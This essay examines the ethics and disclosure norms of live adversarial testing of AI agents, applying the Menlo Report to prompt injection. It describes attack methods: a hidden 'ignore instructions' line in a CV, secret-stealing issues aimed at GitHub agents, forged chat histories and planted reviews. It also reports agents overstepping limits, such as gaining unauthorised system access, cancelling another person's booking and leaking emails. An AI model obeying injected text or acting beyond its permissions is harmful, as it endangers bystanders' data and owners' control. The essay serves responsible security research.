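# Ethics and disclosure norms for live adversarial testing of deployed AI agents

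## What live testing of AI agents involves and whom it can affect

Live testing of AI agents means attacking an agent in the service people use, rather than in a test copy, to find its faults before criminals do. Academic researchers and security firms both do it. It grew out of penetration testing, in which an expert breaks into a computer system to show the owner how an intruder could, but that model fits agents less well for two reasons. First, an agent works on mail, files and websites that belong to many people, so a test can affect someone who never agreed to take part. Second, several companies have usually built parts of the agent, so it is often unclear who should be told about a fault.

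An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as email, a browser or a command line. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) distinguishes agents from chatbots by a loop in which the model plans a step, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs to ask the user something. Even a routine task can involve systems that the user does not own. For example, an agent given receipts from a business trip transcribes each photo, works out the vendor and the amount, and files the claim in the company's expense system. If the system rejects a hotel bill, the agent may ask to open the expense policy on a shared drive.

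### How prompt injection works

Most of the attacks discussed here are prompt injections, in which an attacker places text where an agent will read it and words it so that the agent treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. The recruiter's software combines the scoring instruction and the CV into one text. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the system to ignore its instructions and approve the application. The model predicts the next word or word fragment from the whole text, and nothing in that text reliably separates the recruiter's instruction from the candidate's, so the hidden line may work as if the recruiter had written it. The candidate can do this without access to the recruiter's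 system, just by submitting a CV.

Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers can prevent this with a technique that stops the database from interpreting the input as a command. David C argues that designers should instead limit what a misled AI agent can do, because language models have no built-in distinction between instructions and data and so may never get an equivalent fix. If so, a disclosure procedure that waits for a fix may never get a complete one.

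*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) distinguishes three parties in a typical case: a user with a legitimate task, the agent, and an outside source the agent consults. A tester who plants text takes the place of the outside source. The user whose agent then misbehaves may never have heard of the tester.

Planted text of this kind is already common. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, confirmed about 15,400 instances, most of them from a crawl of 1.2 billion web addresses. Many were attempts by site owners to protect their content or expose bots. In controlled trials on 13 models, compliance with the planted instructions peaked at 8 percent, for smaller models reading plain text, and fell to about 1 percent or less when the models received the page with its structure intact. A tester who plants one more instruction on the open web therefore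 hardly adds a new hazard there. These findings are weak evidence about the risk of a test aimed at a particular agent with access to someone's mailbox.

### The layers of a deployed agent

Anthropic divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment. When assigning responsibility, it helps to split the environment in two, because the company that runs a service and the person who deploys an agent on it are seldom the same.

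| Layer | What it contains | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained language model that picks each step | The model vendor, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google |
| Surrounding software (the harness) | The loop, standing instructions, guardrails and handling of context | The agent maker |
| Tool connectors | Links to email, calendars, databases and browsers | The agent maker, or an outside developer who publishes the connector |
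| Platform | The code host, cloud, mail service or social network where the agent runs or acts | The company that runs that service |
| Operator's settings | Accounts, permissions, and rules on which actions need approval | The operator, meaning the person or organisation that runs this particular agent |

One company can control several of these layers, as OpenAI does with both the model and the surrounding software of its ChatGPT Agent. HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, by contrast runs only on OpenAI's models. HubSpot supplies the software and templates, and the business customer fills in the templates and decides which actions require approval. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), which documents 30 prominent agents, notes that with products like Breeze, neither the platform nor the customer can fully see what the other has contributed. It also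 reports that almost all the agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and that 20 of the 30 support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools.

This arrangement makes it hard to judge from outside how widely a fault applies. A weakness in a model may recur in many companies' products, while a careless permission concerns one operator. A tester who watches an agent forward a private email often cannot tell which layer allowed it. Anthropic points out that a well-trained model can still be exploited through a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool.

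### Four test settings

Where a test takes place matters at least as much as the method of attack for bystanders (people affected by the test who are neither the tester nor the system's owner). From least to most risky for others, a test can run in a simulated copy, in the tester's own accounts on a production service, in a live deployment built for the study, or on strangers' agents.

The safest way to test an agent is in a simulation. The experiments in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) took place entirely inside AgentDojo, a public test framework, and involved no human participants or live systems. Simulations can also be large and fairly elaborate. For the public competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the organisers worked with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies to build 41 scenarios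 covering tool-using, coding and computer-operating agents. Contestants knew more about each agent's conversation and tools than a real attacker normally would, so the organisers treat the results as an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to a single attack, not an estimate of how often real attacks happen.

Testing in a simulated copy can harm almost nobody as long as the copy is isolated from outside systems. Isolation matters because models can enter systems without permission. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems.

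Risk to others rises when testers use their own accounts on a production service. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) tested OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that connects a model to messaging, files and other tools. The researchers owned the installation and every account, ran the payment service in test mode, sent email only to addresses they controlled, and confined file operations to a workspace with automatic backup. With such precautions, the tester bears the loss from a deleted file or an unexpected bill, but the operators of the production service may still spend time investigating an alarm caused by the test.

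Even testers who keep to their own accounts can endanger other users if the attack text has to sit on a shared service. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a study of MCP connectors, describes a way to avoid this risk. A full demonstration would normally mean leaving a working injection in an outside data source, where other people might encounter it. The testers instead put a harmless marker in the remote source, confirmed that the connector fetched it, and only then swapped in the attack text, inside a copy of the connector running on their own machine. They also excluded any tool whose test would have required an irreversible action or affected resources outside their control, which left fewer tools they could test directly.

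In a live deployment built for a study, researchers set up their own agents with working email accounts and public channels, and invite people to attack them. Participants can consent, but people whose messages are in an agent's mailbox, or whom the agent writes to, have generally not consented. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week deployment of this kind that led to leaked emails, a wiped mail setup, wasted computing resources and public posts.

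Testing agents that belong to strangers carries the greatest risk. This is easiest to observe on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. Anyone with an account can file an issue (a bug report or request) there, and many projects now run agents that read and sort new issues. These agents often hold access tokens that let them change the project. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million issues, proposed code changes and comments for text hidden from human readers but visible to agents. They confirmed 43 attacks. Of these, 24 addressed a specific agent run by the project, and 19 tried to steal secrets such as access tokens. A stolen token can expose a project's private material or let someone alter code that its users install. Even a harmless probe takes volunteers time to investigate and may leave them warier of outside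 contributions.

Some of the 43 look like security research. Six sent data to services such as webhook.site, which researchers favour for proving that an attack ran. Nakibly and Babo count these as attacks because such a service can receive real secrets and the victim cannot tell a successful probe from a crime. They excluded 11 declared tests that were recognisable as tests and could do no harm, for instance because they directed the agent to an address that cannot receive data. They did not exclude text that merely claimed to be a test if it also asked the agent to run commands, because an attacker can easily make the same claim.

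A live test can affect outsiders even when the tester owns the page. One account planted the same lure in eleven of its own repositories, demanding that any agent that took up the task, which would have belonged to someone else, first promote the account's other projects. Nakibly and Babo therefore define an attack by its victim, regardless of who wrote the text, and this seems the right way to classify live tests too. Planted text can also remain after a test ends. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still in place, where any later agent could read them.

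Nakibly and Babo used an easier method to learn part of what those probes might have shown: they replayed all 43 attacks offline against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19 percent of them, and none succeeded once the software stripped out the hidden comments. However, an offline replay cannot reproduce every project's permissions and settings, which advocates of live testing want to cover.

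### Why agents differ from ordinary software as test targets

A tester can usually list in advance what a conventional tool will do and limit where it does it. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) contrasts such tools with agents, whose actions vary from run to run and are hard to explain both beforehand and afterwards. The paper is about agents used as attack tools, but the contrast also applies to agents as targets. An agent that causes no harm in a rehearsal may still cause harm in a live test, and one failed attack does not show that an agent is safe. An injection that works in 8 percent of independent runs takes an average of twelve or thirteen attempts to succeed once, and each attempt on a live service could affect a bystander.

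The system being tested can also change. A vendor can change the model behind a product without telling its users, and some products choose the model automatically. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) notes that the harness, the software around the model, encodes assumptions about what a model cannot do, which become outdated as models improve. A finding therefore describes one combination of model and software at one time. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report faults in AI systems, found that developers need to know the model, its version, the channel through which the tester reached it and the location. Most reporting forms collect only the model's name.

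A single action by an agent can also affect people other than its user. ZwillGen's *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026) describes an Australian gym member who asked an assistant to book a class. Although nobody had attacked the agent, it tried out a cancellation function on another member, cancelling that person's hold and moving its own user up the waiting list. ZwillGen, a law firm that tests agents, sensibly sets the test accounts, data boundaries, prohibited actions and stop conditions before it begins, but a stop condition is only useful if the tester can stop the agent. Staufer and colleagues found no documented stop option for four of the 30 agents they examined. For 21 of the 30, they found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI, so a person who receives a strange message during a test may not know that a machine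 sent it or whom to complain to.

### The vocabulary of disclosure

Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. Vulnerability is a narrower term, which the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. An agent that insults customers has a flaw but not a vulnerability under that definition. An incident is an event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy, so a live test that leaks a stranger's data causes an incident.

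Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) means privately reporting a fault to those who can fix it, allowing time for a fix, and then publishing. CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* is a standard account. The embargo is the agreed period during which the fault is kept private. A coordinator is a neutral body that passes reports between finders and vendors. CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University, is a coordinator that decides whether to take a case and contacts the vendor. It typically plans to publish 45 days after its first attempt at contact, unless it negotiates another date with the reporter. It can turn down valid reports, for example because they are minor or its staff are short of time.

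A CVE number, formally a CVE ID, identifies one specific vulnerability so that different organisations can be sure they mean the same one. CVE numbers do not suit every finding about agents. The CVE Program advises, with some exceptions, against counting the mere ability to evade an inherently imperfect detector as a vulnerability, and many defences against prompt injection are such detectors.

Researchers already differ over what these practices require of them. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* reported its case-study finding to the relevant maintainer. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026), which staged injections against agents in isolated workspaces, reported nothing to any vendor, on the grounds that the attacks relied on a known class of weakness rather than an undisclosed product defect. Neither study attacked a stranger's agent. When a test does reach other people, the first question is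 whether it is permissible to run at all, and the second is whom the tester must tell about the findings and when. The Menlo Report of 2012, a US statement of ethical principles for computing research, is a common starting point for the first question.

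## The Menlo Report's four principles applied to agent testing

*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012) sets out four principles for research on computers and networks: respect for persons, beneficence, justice, and respect for law and public interest. It was written a decade before language-model agents, with botnets and network monitoring in mind. The principles still fit agent testing fairly well because they were meant for studies that target a machine but can hurt the people who depend on it.

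### From medical experiments to botnets

The first three principles come from the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement on medical and behavioural research by a US national commission. Congress created the commission in 1974 after several scandals, the best known in Tuskegee, Alabama. Doctors there followed the course of syphilis in poor Black men from 1932 to 1972, and withheld penicillin long after it was widely known to work. Federal regulations turned the Belmont principles into requirements for ethics boards in 1981, and fifteen more departments and agencies adopted the core of those regulations in 1991 as the Common Rule. *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research* (Bailey, Dittrich and Kenneally, 2013), usually called the Companion, recounts this history and adds practical questions and 21 case studies to the Menlo Report.

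Computer security research mostly developed outside this system. By the late 2000s researchers were studying botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely, and some had worked out how to take botnets over. In *Towards Community Standards for Ethical Behavior in Computer Security Research*, Dittrich, Bailey and Dietrich (2009) asked whether someone with that power could just clean up the infected machines, and whether researchers may deceive users to understand how deception works on them.

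Finn and Shilton (2023), in *Ethics governance development*, interviewed 11 of the 15 people whom the Menlo Report lists as participants. The group grew out of PREDICT, a US Department of Homeland Security programme for sharing network data among researchers. Its workshops usually took place the day before or after PREDICT meetings, so most attendees were network and security researchers, along with some lawyers. Several had sat on conference committees that received papers they found technically good but ethically worrying. One interviewee recalled researchers reading such papers and concluding that they could use the same approach.

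An ethics board normally starts by asking whether a study has human subjects. Under the Common Rule, a human subject is a living individual about whom an investigator obtains data through intervention or interaction, or obtains identifiable private information. A researcher who takes over a botnet can say, with some truth, that she deals only with machines, even though a mistake could crash thousands of people's computers. *The Menlo Report* therefore proposes asking whether the research could harm humans, even if they are not its subjects.

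An agent test shows why the change matters. A tester who sends a hostile message to an agent interacts with a program and may collect no personal data. If the agent responds by emailing a customer list to the wrong address, it harms people the board never considered. A careful board might catch this even under the old definition, since "intervention" includes manipulating a person's environment for research, and the working group thought this could extend to someone's computing devices. But a tester can't count on the board reading it that way.

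### Working out who could be harmed

Before applying any principle, a researcher has to identify the stakeholders, meaning everyone with something to gain or lose. *The Menlo Report* lists researchers, users and other affected people, criminals, network and platform owners, government bodies and society at large. It includes criminals because they also read published research. Bailey and colleagues group stakeholders by role. Primary stakeholders are those who ultimately benefit or are harmed, typically the end users. Secondary stakeholders, such as service providers, are intermediaries between the research and those users. Key stakeholders can decide how the project turns out, and include the researcher, the vendors and any attackers.

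The list of layers in the previous section covers most of an agent's secondary and key stakeholders. The primary stakeholders are harder to identify because they depend on what the agent can reach. A tester has to check, for each of the agent's tools, whose data it can read and whom it can contact or charge. An agent with a calendar tool, for example, can affect everyone the user might meet. If the tester can't find out which tools the agent has, she can't complete the list, which is already a reason to hold back from a live test.

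The speed of potential harm matters as well as its reach. Bailey and colleagues point out that researchers in a medical trial can often notice problems and stop before every subject has taken part, whereas a computer experiment can affect millions of devices in seconds. Few agent tests approach that scale, but an agent can still send a message before the tester reads the log.

### Respect for persons

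*The Menlo Report* divides consent into notice, comprehension and voluntariness. The researcher describes the study and its risks, and the participant understands them, agrees freely and can later withdraw without penalty. Consent to one study does not extend to another, and one member of a group cannot consent for the rest. Researchers should also respect people who are affected by the study but are not its targets.

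The owner of a mailbox can let a tester attack the agent that reads her mail, but she can't consent for the people who wrote to her. The right to withdraw is also hard to honor, because an agent can't take back an email it has sent. A person who objects afterwards can at most ask for the data the tester recorded to be deleted.

Sometimes researchers can't get consent from everyone, for example when they study traffic from millions of users on a major internet link. They can then ask an ethics board for a waiver. The Common Rule sets four conditions, and the board must find that all of them hold:

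1. The research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects.
2. The waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
3. The research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver.
4. Whenever appropriate, the researcher gives the subjects further relevant information afterwards.

The decision to waive consent belongs to an ethics board. In its *Response to Comments Received for "The Menlo Report"* (2012), DHS agreed with commenters that the report's text had to make clear that researchers may not waive consent themselves. Many security firms have no ethics board, so strictly speaking nobody can grant them a waiver.

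It is hard to show that a test poses minimal risk when the agent has powerful tools and behaves unpredictably. *The Menlo Report* tells review boards to compare a study's risks with those people already face in normal computer use, including crashes and infections. That comparison offers little support for attacking an agent with access to a stranger's mail, because most people do not expect anyone to attack such an agent.

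Under the third condition, Bailey and colleagues say, consent must be impracticable, not merely difficult or inconvenient. They also ask whether seeking consent would damage the validity of the results. In a phishing study it may, since people who know about the fake emails behave differently. This argument is much weaker for agents, because an operator's consent does not make a model more careful as long as the text the model reads doesn't mention the test. A tester can therefore often ask the operator and still get a valid result. The exception is a test of the operator's staff, such as whether anyone notices a hijacked agent and stops it. Even then, a manager could approve the test without telling the staff.

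The fourth condition, debriefing, needs preparation. Boards often require researchers to notify people afterwards and let them have their data destroyed. A tester can do this only if she has recorded whose information the agent handled, which means keeping some data she would rather not hold. A short log of identifiers, deleted after the notices go out, seems a reasonable compromise.

#### Platform owners as proxies

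When a researcher can't reach individual users, *The Menlo Report* suggests that a network or platform owner may be able to consent on its customers' behalf. Commenters were uneasy about this, and DHS replied that a revision would replace "proxy" with the Common Rule's term, "legally authorized representative". The August 2012 text contains both terms, which differ in substance. A legally authorized representative is someone like the parent of a minor, and it is far from obvious that a company gains comparable authority when customers click through its terms of service. The working group advised researchers to check what users had agreed to, and to take any restrictions as seriously as any permissions.

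Researchers testing agents also have to decide which company to ask for permission. A model vendor can permit attacks on its model, but it has no relationship with the customers of a shop that uses the model. A code host knows its users but does not own their projects. The agent's operator usually has the closest relationship with the people at risk, so its permission matters most, though only for minor risks. A travel agency can reasonably accept a few odd messages to its booking agent on its customers' behalf, but not the exposure of their passports.

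Relying on proxies also skews who takes part, because companies differ in how well they understand a request and how willing they are to help. The working group thought that requiring every company to agree might make useful research impossible, but that risky research without the companies' involvement, or at least their awareness, might do more harm.

### Beneficence

Beneficence means avoiding harm, maximizing probable benefits and minimizing probable harms. *The Menlo Report* does not require zero risk, and DHS defended this by noting that US ethics boards don't either. Only benefits to society count, so a security firm can include the protection other users get from the fix but not the publicity it gets from a striking demonstration.

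Bailey and colleagues divide harms into those to confidentiality, integrity and availability. For an agent, these might be a leaked email, a changed record, and a service that stops working because the tester has used up its budget. They also ask whether research needs to happen in production environments at all, or whether simulated or isolated systems could give the same results, at least to begin with. A tester who takes this question seriously starts with a copy of the system and tests the live one only for what the copy can't show. She should be able to say what that is before she starts.

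Three of the Companion's cases show how researchers have handled this balance. In 2009 a team at the University of California, Santa Barbara took control of the Torpig botnet by registering two domains it was due to contact. In ten days they received over 70 gigabytes of stolen data, including credentials for 8,310 accounts at financial and other institutions. They could have tried to disable the infected machines by sending blank configuration files, but didn't because they couldn't foresee the consequences. They gave the data to internet providers and law enforcement agencies.

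The BBC was less cautious the same year. For a television programme, its staff bought the use of a botnet, sent spam to email accounts they had set up themselves, and attacked a website with its owner's consent. These targets were well chosen, but the botnet's computers belonged to strangers. The staff then left messages on those computers and disabled the malicious software. A law firm said they had probably broken the UK's Computer Misuse Act, and the BBC replied that there was a powerful public interest in the demonstration. Agent testers can make the same mistake by using someone else's agent to send stolen data, even if they own the account that receives it.

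By contrast, the team running Botlab, a system for studying spam botnets, stopped searching for new malware after realising that even harmless-looking commands could make its captive bots damage outside systems. It also blocked all outgoing connections except those to a few known control servers, which ended its analysis of one major botnet. Bailey and colleagues note that this caution also limited the good the researchers could do later. The team's decision is still the best precedent for agent testers, who face the same uncertainty about the effects of harmless-looking commands.

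#### Planning for harm that happens anyway

Since harm can occur despite precautions, Bailey and colleagues ask for a response plan for foreseeable harms, a general contingency plan for unlikely but severe ones, and a threshold at which the research stops. *The Menlo Report* recommends checklists and a list of people to contact. For an agent test, the plan should specify how the tester will stop the agent, which of its actions they can reverse, who can revoke its access, and whom they will call first. Some agents have no documented way to stop them, so a phone number for the operator may be more useful than the rest of the plan.

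A tester may not know whom the agent has harmed, or may know only an email address. In such cases the working group suggests notifying a service provider or another body that has the authority and ability to help, though it warns that these bodies differ in how well they can act on a notice. In one of the Companion's cases, researchers found data stolen from 173,000 computers, too many for them to contact the owners. They passed the data to AusCERT, an Australian incident response team, which arranged for victims to be told. After an agent test, the operator can notify victims, because it usually holds its customers' contact details. The tester then needs to check that the notices went out.

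### Justice

Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. *The Menlo Report* says researchers should not select people arbitrarily, or target a population because it is convenient. Agent testers are tempted to do this because small open-source projects and small shops are easy to reach and have no legal department, while the large companies that would gain most from the findings can protect themselves. A tester who picks volunteers' projects for this reason puts the burden of improving everyone else's security on those volunteers. The working group does explicitly approve of choosing willing organisations.

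The working group also treats the publication of a vulnerability as a question of fairness. If criminals can exploit the information faster than others can act on it, publication helps the criminals first and harms the system's users. Bailey and colleagues suggest comparing the two speeds statistically. For any one system, let *A* be the time from publication until someone attacks it and *F* the time until someone protects it. The more likely *A* is to be smaller than *F*, the more publication exposes the system. A private report before publication gives defenders a head start and so lowers the chance that an attack comes first.

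The Companion describes two contrasting disclosures. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a practical attack on the system that translates web names into addresses, which affected software serving 40 to 70 percent of internet users. He organised the repairs before giving any details and asked other researchers not to speculate in public. By the time of the announcement, hundreds of millions of users were protected. The following year an anonymous researcher spent about two weeks trying to explain flaws in Kloxo, a web-hosting tool, to its maker, then gave up and posted full instructions for exploiting them. Within days attackers had hit several sites, and one hosting company lost more than 100,000 accounts.

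The comparison isn't entirely fair to the second researcher, who did try, and whose silence would have left the same flaws open to anyone else who found them. But it shows that how a researcher publishes can matter as much as whether they publish. Bailey and colleagues tell researchers to consider how the vendor has handled past reports, how severe the harm could be, and how likely an attack is before a fix. Prompt injection complicates this because it may never be completely fixed. For an agent, *F* is better understood as the time until the operator removes a dangerous permission or adds an approval step. The operator can do that in an afternoon if someone tells them about the problem, but otherwise may never do it.

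### Respect for law and public interest

The working group added the fourth principle, which covers compliance with the law, transparency and accountability. *The Menlo Report* asks researchers to find out which laws, contracts and private agreements apply, and to design the study to comply with them. A board's waiver of consent does not remove legal risk, since trespass and privacy laws may still require the system owner's permission. Researchers testing an agent may need to read the terms set by the model vendor, the agent maker, the platform and the operator. Bailey and colleagues recommend starting from the people who have legally protected interests, rather than looking for an interpretation of the law that permits the study.

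Transparency means that researchers explain why they need to interact with a system, what risks they saw and how they reduced them. Accountability means that they document their methods, ethical evaluation and results, and answer for their actions. A tester can do much of this with little effort by keeping a complete log of what she sent and what the agent did, and by giving the operator a name and address for complaints. The Companion's last case lacked this accountability. An anonymous researcher used hundreds of thousands of other people's poorly secured devices to scan the whole internet for several weeks and released the results publicly, and the devices' owners had nobody to complain to.

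*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that teams who test AI systems by attacking them often lack explicit accountability mechanisms. Before conventional security teams start, they agree rules of engagement with the host organisation that cover the scope, the kind of attacker they will imitate and the legal position. The paper recommends that AI testers do the same, and that hosts in return protect good-faith testers and accept their reports. This is sound advice where there is a single host, but a tester of agents may have to agree rules with an operator who doesn't control the model and can't make commitments on the platform's behalf.

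### A worked example: the customer-service agent

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether she can hijack the customer-service agent on a small shop's website, using only her own customer account. The case is invented, but *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer et al., 2025) provides realistic details. It studies 17 plugins that add a ready-made chatbot to a website and reports finding them on more than 10,000 sites.

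In this example the shop uses a plugin that connects to a commercial model, and pays for the model's use through its own account with the vendor. The agent can look up orders. It also draws on text that the plugin has copied from the shop's web pages, which include customer reviews. The researcher has two attacks in mind:

- **Forging the conversation.** Eight of the 17 plugins send the earlier messages from the visitor's browser without checking that they are genuine. A visitor can thus insert messages that seem to come from the shop. Kaya and colleagues found that this made unintended behaviour three to eight times as likely.
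- **Planting a review.** Fifteen plugins can copy a site's text automatically, and do not separate the shop's own words from those of strangers. About 13 percent of the online shops in a random sample had already exposed their chatbots to such outside text.

Her own account limits the harm less than she might expect.

| Stakeholder | What could go wrong | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Other customers | The agent shows her a stranger's order, or a planted review misleads someone else's chat | Use two accounts of her own, each with an order; never guess order numbers; plant nothing on the live site |
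| The shop | She runs up its bill or uses up its allowance, so the agent stops working | Cap the number of messages; offer to pay for them |
| Shop staff | They spend hours investigating a strange conversation | Agree a time and a contact person |
| Plugin maker | Criminals learn of a fault before it can respond | Report privately first |
| Model vendor | Its abuse systems might flag the shop's account | Check the vendor's terms with the shop |
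| Other shops with the same plugin | Publication exposes them | Hold back working attack text until a fix is out |
| The researcher | The shop closes her account or takes legal action | Get permission in writing |

A few hundred test messages could use up a small shop's chatbot budget and leave its real customers without help. When Kaya and colleagues spot-checked 200 sites, they found 37 with a visible chatbot that did not work, and 13 of these had run out of their OpenAI allowance.

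A waiver of consent requires that the research be impracticable without it and that the risk be minimal. The customers can't all give consent, but the researcher can email the shop for permission, and she can install the same plugin on her own website with invented customers. Kaya and colleagues measured their attacks in controlled experiments, using settings they had seen on real sites. Since the researcher can answer most of her questions with a copy, she can't claim that the research would be impracticable without a waiver. The risk may not be minimal either, because an order record can contain a home address.

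She should therefore begin with the copy, where she can forge conversations and plant reviews as often as she likes. She can't learn from the copy how this shop has configured its agent. If that matters, she can ask the shop for permission to run a short live check, in which she signs in to one of her accounts and tries to make the agent reveal the other account's order. Even if the shop agrees, she should plant the review only in the copy, because on the live site it could enter other customers' conversations.

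If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success, a tester needs 11 attempts if the attack works a quarter of the time and 59 if it works 5 percent of the time. It makes sense to measure rare failures in a copy of the agent and to use a dozen or so live messages to confirm a common one.

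If the agent shows the tester a stranger's order, she stops, keeps no copy of the details and tells the shop the same day so that it can inform the customer. She also reports the forged-message fault to the plugin maker, because the shop can't repair it and other shops have it too.

If the shop refuses or never answers, she does not attack the live agent. Silence isn't permission, and she loses little by stopping, because her copy of the plugin already gives her enough for a useful report to its maker. After Kaya and colleagues made their disclosures, the most widely used plugin received critical fixes, although many others stayed vulnerable. Some security researchers would find this too strict for a dozen messages about her own orders. They are right that the expected harm is small and that a shop that ignores her email may also ignore a real attack. The case for a live test would be stronger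 if she could not obtain the plugin. Kaya and colleagues left out three commercial plugins, used on around 300 sites, because these had no free version or short subscription for local testing. Even then, she could ask the plugin's maker for a test account before turning to a shop.

### Objections to the report

The plainest criticism of the Menlo Report is that it is not binding. In 2012 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, told DHS that non-binding principles are not enforceable and give individuals few rights, and urged the department to follow existing privacy laws instead. Nextgov's *Watchdog group says DHS privacy guidance allows researchers to break the law* (2012) quotes EPIC's Marc Rotenberg, who said agencies could not legally adopt a principle of "knowingly violating federal laws for the sake of research". DHS replied that the report was not official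 policy, was mainly for academic and private researchers, and gave nobody permission to do anything. That reply answers Rotenberg's charge about lawbreaking but concedes that the principles are not enforceable.

Finn and Shilton describe the Menlo Report's publication in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, as the start of a rulemaking process that DHS never completed. Some participants regretted this, while at least one had always worried about inviting regulation. The report gained most of its influence through academic conferences that began asking authors about ethics. A security firm that tests agents and publishes on its own blog never goes through a conference committee and may not have an ethics board, so following the principles is entirely voluntary for it.

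Other critics object to the choice of framework. *The Menlo Report* states that its working group deliberately did not explore alternatives to Belmont. DHS defended the decision, arguing that ethics boards already used the Belmont model well beyond medicine. Finn and Shilton also found more practical reasons. Participants admired how long the Belmont principles had lasted, and the boards that applied them already existed. The organisers had approached ethics scholars, but none volunteered, and no social scientists or representatives of the public took part. One participant thought in retrospect that the group had probably tried too hard to mirror Belmont's structure.

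The Menlo Report builds on the Belmont Report, which grew out of harms to individual patients, and several Menlo participants worried that this approach would miss harms to groups and institutions. Agent testing can cause such harms. If repeated tests make the volunteers on an open-source project suspicious of every newcomer, the project is worse off, even though it is hard to name an individual victim. Testers can record this damage in the stakeholder analysis, but the analysis doesn't determine how much weight it should get. A framework built around communities might give it more.

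Ethics boards are another weak point, as the working group admitted. Boards with little technical expertise may fail to see that a study carries more than minimal risk, and exempt it from full review. Finn and Shilton heard of boards that approved research which may have been illegal, and of others that allowed deception but forbade recording the data that would have made the study useful. Bailey and colleagues point to the committees that oversee work with dangerous viruses as a possible model. These committees have more specialists, review projects more often and assign each project to a defined level of containment. A similar system could work for agents, with one level for isolated copies and stricter ones for live agents that can spend money or contact strangers. Until such a system exists, most of the responsibility stays with researchers, who according to the working group must explain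 the risks to the board rather than wait for it to find them.

The principles can conflict, and the report does not rank them. Matthew Salganik, who recommends them to social scientists in Bit by Bit's *Four principles*, accepts that applying them can require difficult balancing, but argues that they clarify trade-offs and help researchers explain their reasoning. That defence is fair for most conflicts but less convincing for the one within the fourth principle, which combines law and public interest. Finn and Shilton describe this combination as a compromise between participants who thought existing law was enough and those who wanted network data treated as data about people. When commenters asked what to do if law and public interest diverged, DHS said that this was beyond the report's scope. Under the report, researchers need only have an ethically defensible justification and accept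 the consequences.

A tester might suspect that a widely used agent is leaking its users' private messages, but get no reply to her emails to the operator. If she could confirm the leak only by attacking the agent without permission, she could cite the Menlo Report in support of either going ahead or refusing. Respect for law counts against the attack, and the users' interests may count in favour of it.

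## Two views on testing live agents without permission

The Menlo Report can support either decision when an owner does not answer, so testers need another reason to choose. Some security researchers hold that nobody should attack a live agent, however gently, without its owner's authorisation. Others hold that a harmless, limited test can be justified without asking everyone it affects, because attackers do not ask permission and the public needs to know what attackers could do. Several firms acted on the more permissive view in early 2026. The most detailed account of such a test comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

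### The case for testing only with permission

OpenAI's *Red teaming* describes a service that business customers use to attack their own AI applications and agents. Customers may submit only code and other assets that they own or have express authority to test. They may not use the service to look for vulnerabilities in open-source code without OpenAI's written permission. These terms cover one product, but bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders to report vulnerabilities, work similarly. The company publishes a scope that lists the systems outsiders may attack and the methods they may use. A model vendor can include its own model in its scope, but not the shops that use the model.

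The best argument for requiring permission is that the tester lacks the information needed to judge the risk. An operator knows, or can find out, whether an agent has access to a bank account or only posts jokes, but an outsider usually can't. Asking permission leaves the decision to the operator, who has this knowledge and would bear any loss. It also lets the operator tell a test from a crime, which the GitHub projects studied by Nakibly and Babo could not do.

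Small tests also add up. Each tester considers only their own harmless message, but an operator may receive messages from every firm that wants a striking result to publish. A rule that lets one firm test without asking lets every firm do so, and nobody tracks how many test messages an operator receives in total.

Researchers can often do their work with permission, which strengthens the case for requiring it. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, tested ways of tricking personal agents into revealing private data. In one attack, a stranger asks the agent to tidy a shared page that mixes true and false records about someone. The stranger can then tell which records are true, because the agent declines to delete them. The researchers ran most of their experiments on simulated tools, then repeated some on real Gmail and Notion accounts. Before each live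 run, they put an invented email in the agent's inbox and a lure on a Notion page they controlled. The tidying attack leaked 34.7 percent of the sensitive items past an existing defence, which asks a language model to judge whether each disclosure is appropriate. It leaked nothing past the researchers' own defence, FlowSeal, which checks the agent's actions outside the model.

Shim and colleagues registered the accounts only for the study, used fictional people with made-up health details, and deleted everything after each run. They also kept the number of runs small to avoid burdening Google and Notion. But they judged that filling and cleaning real inboxes would be too much work for their main simulation, which covered 105 scenarios, each run three times.

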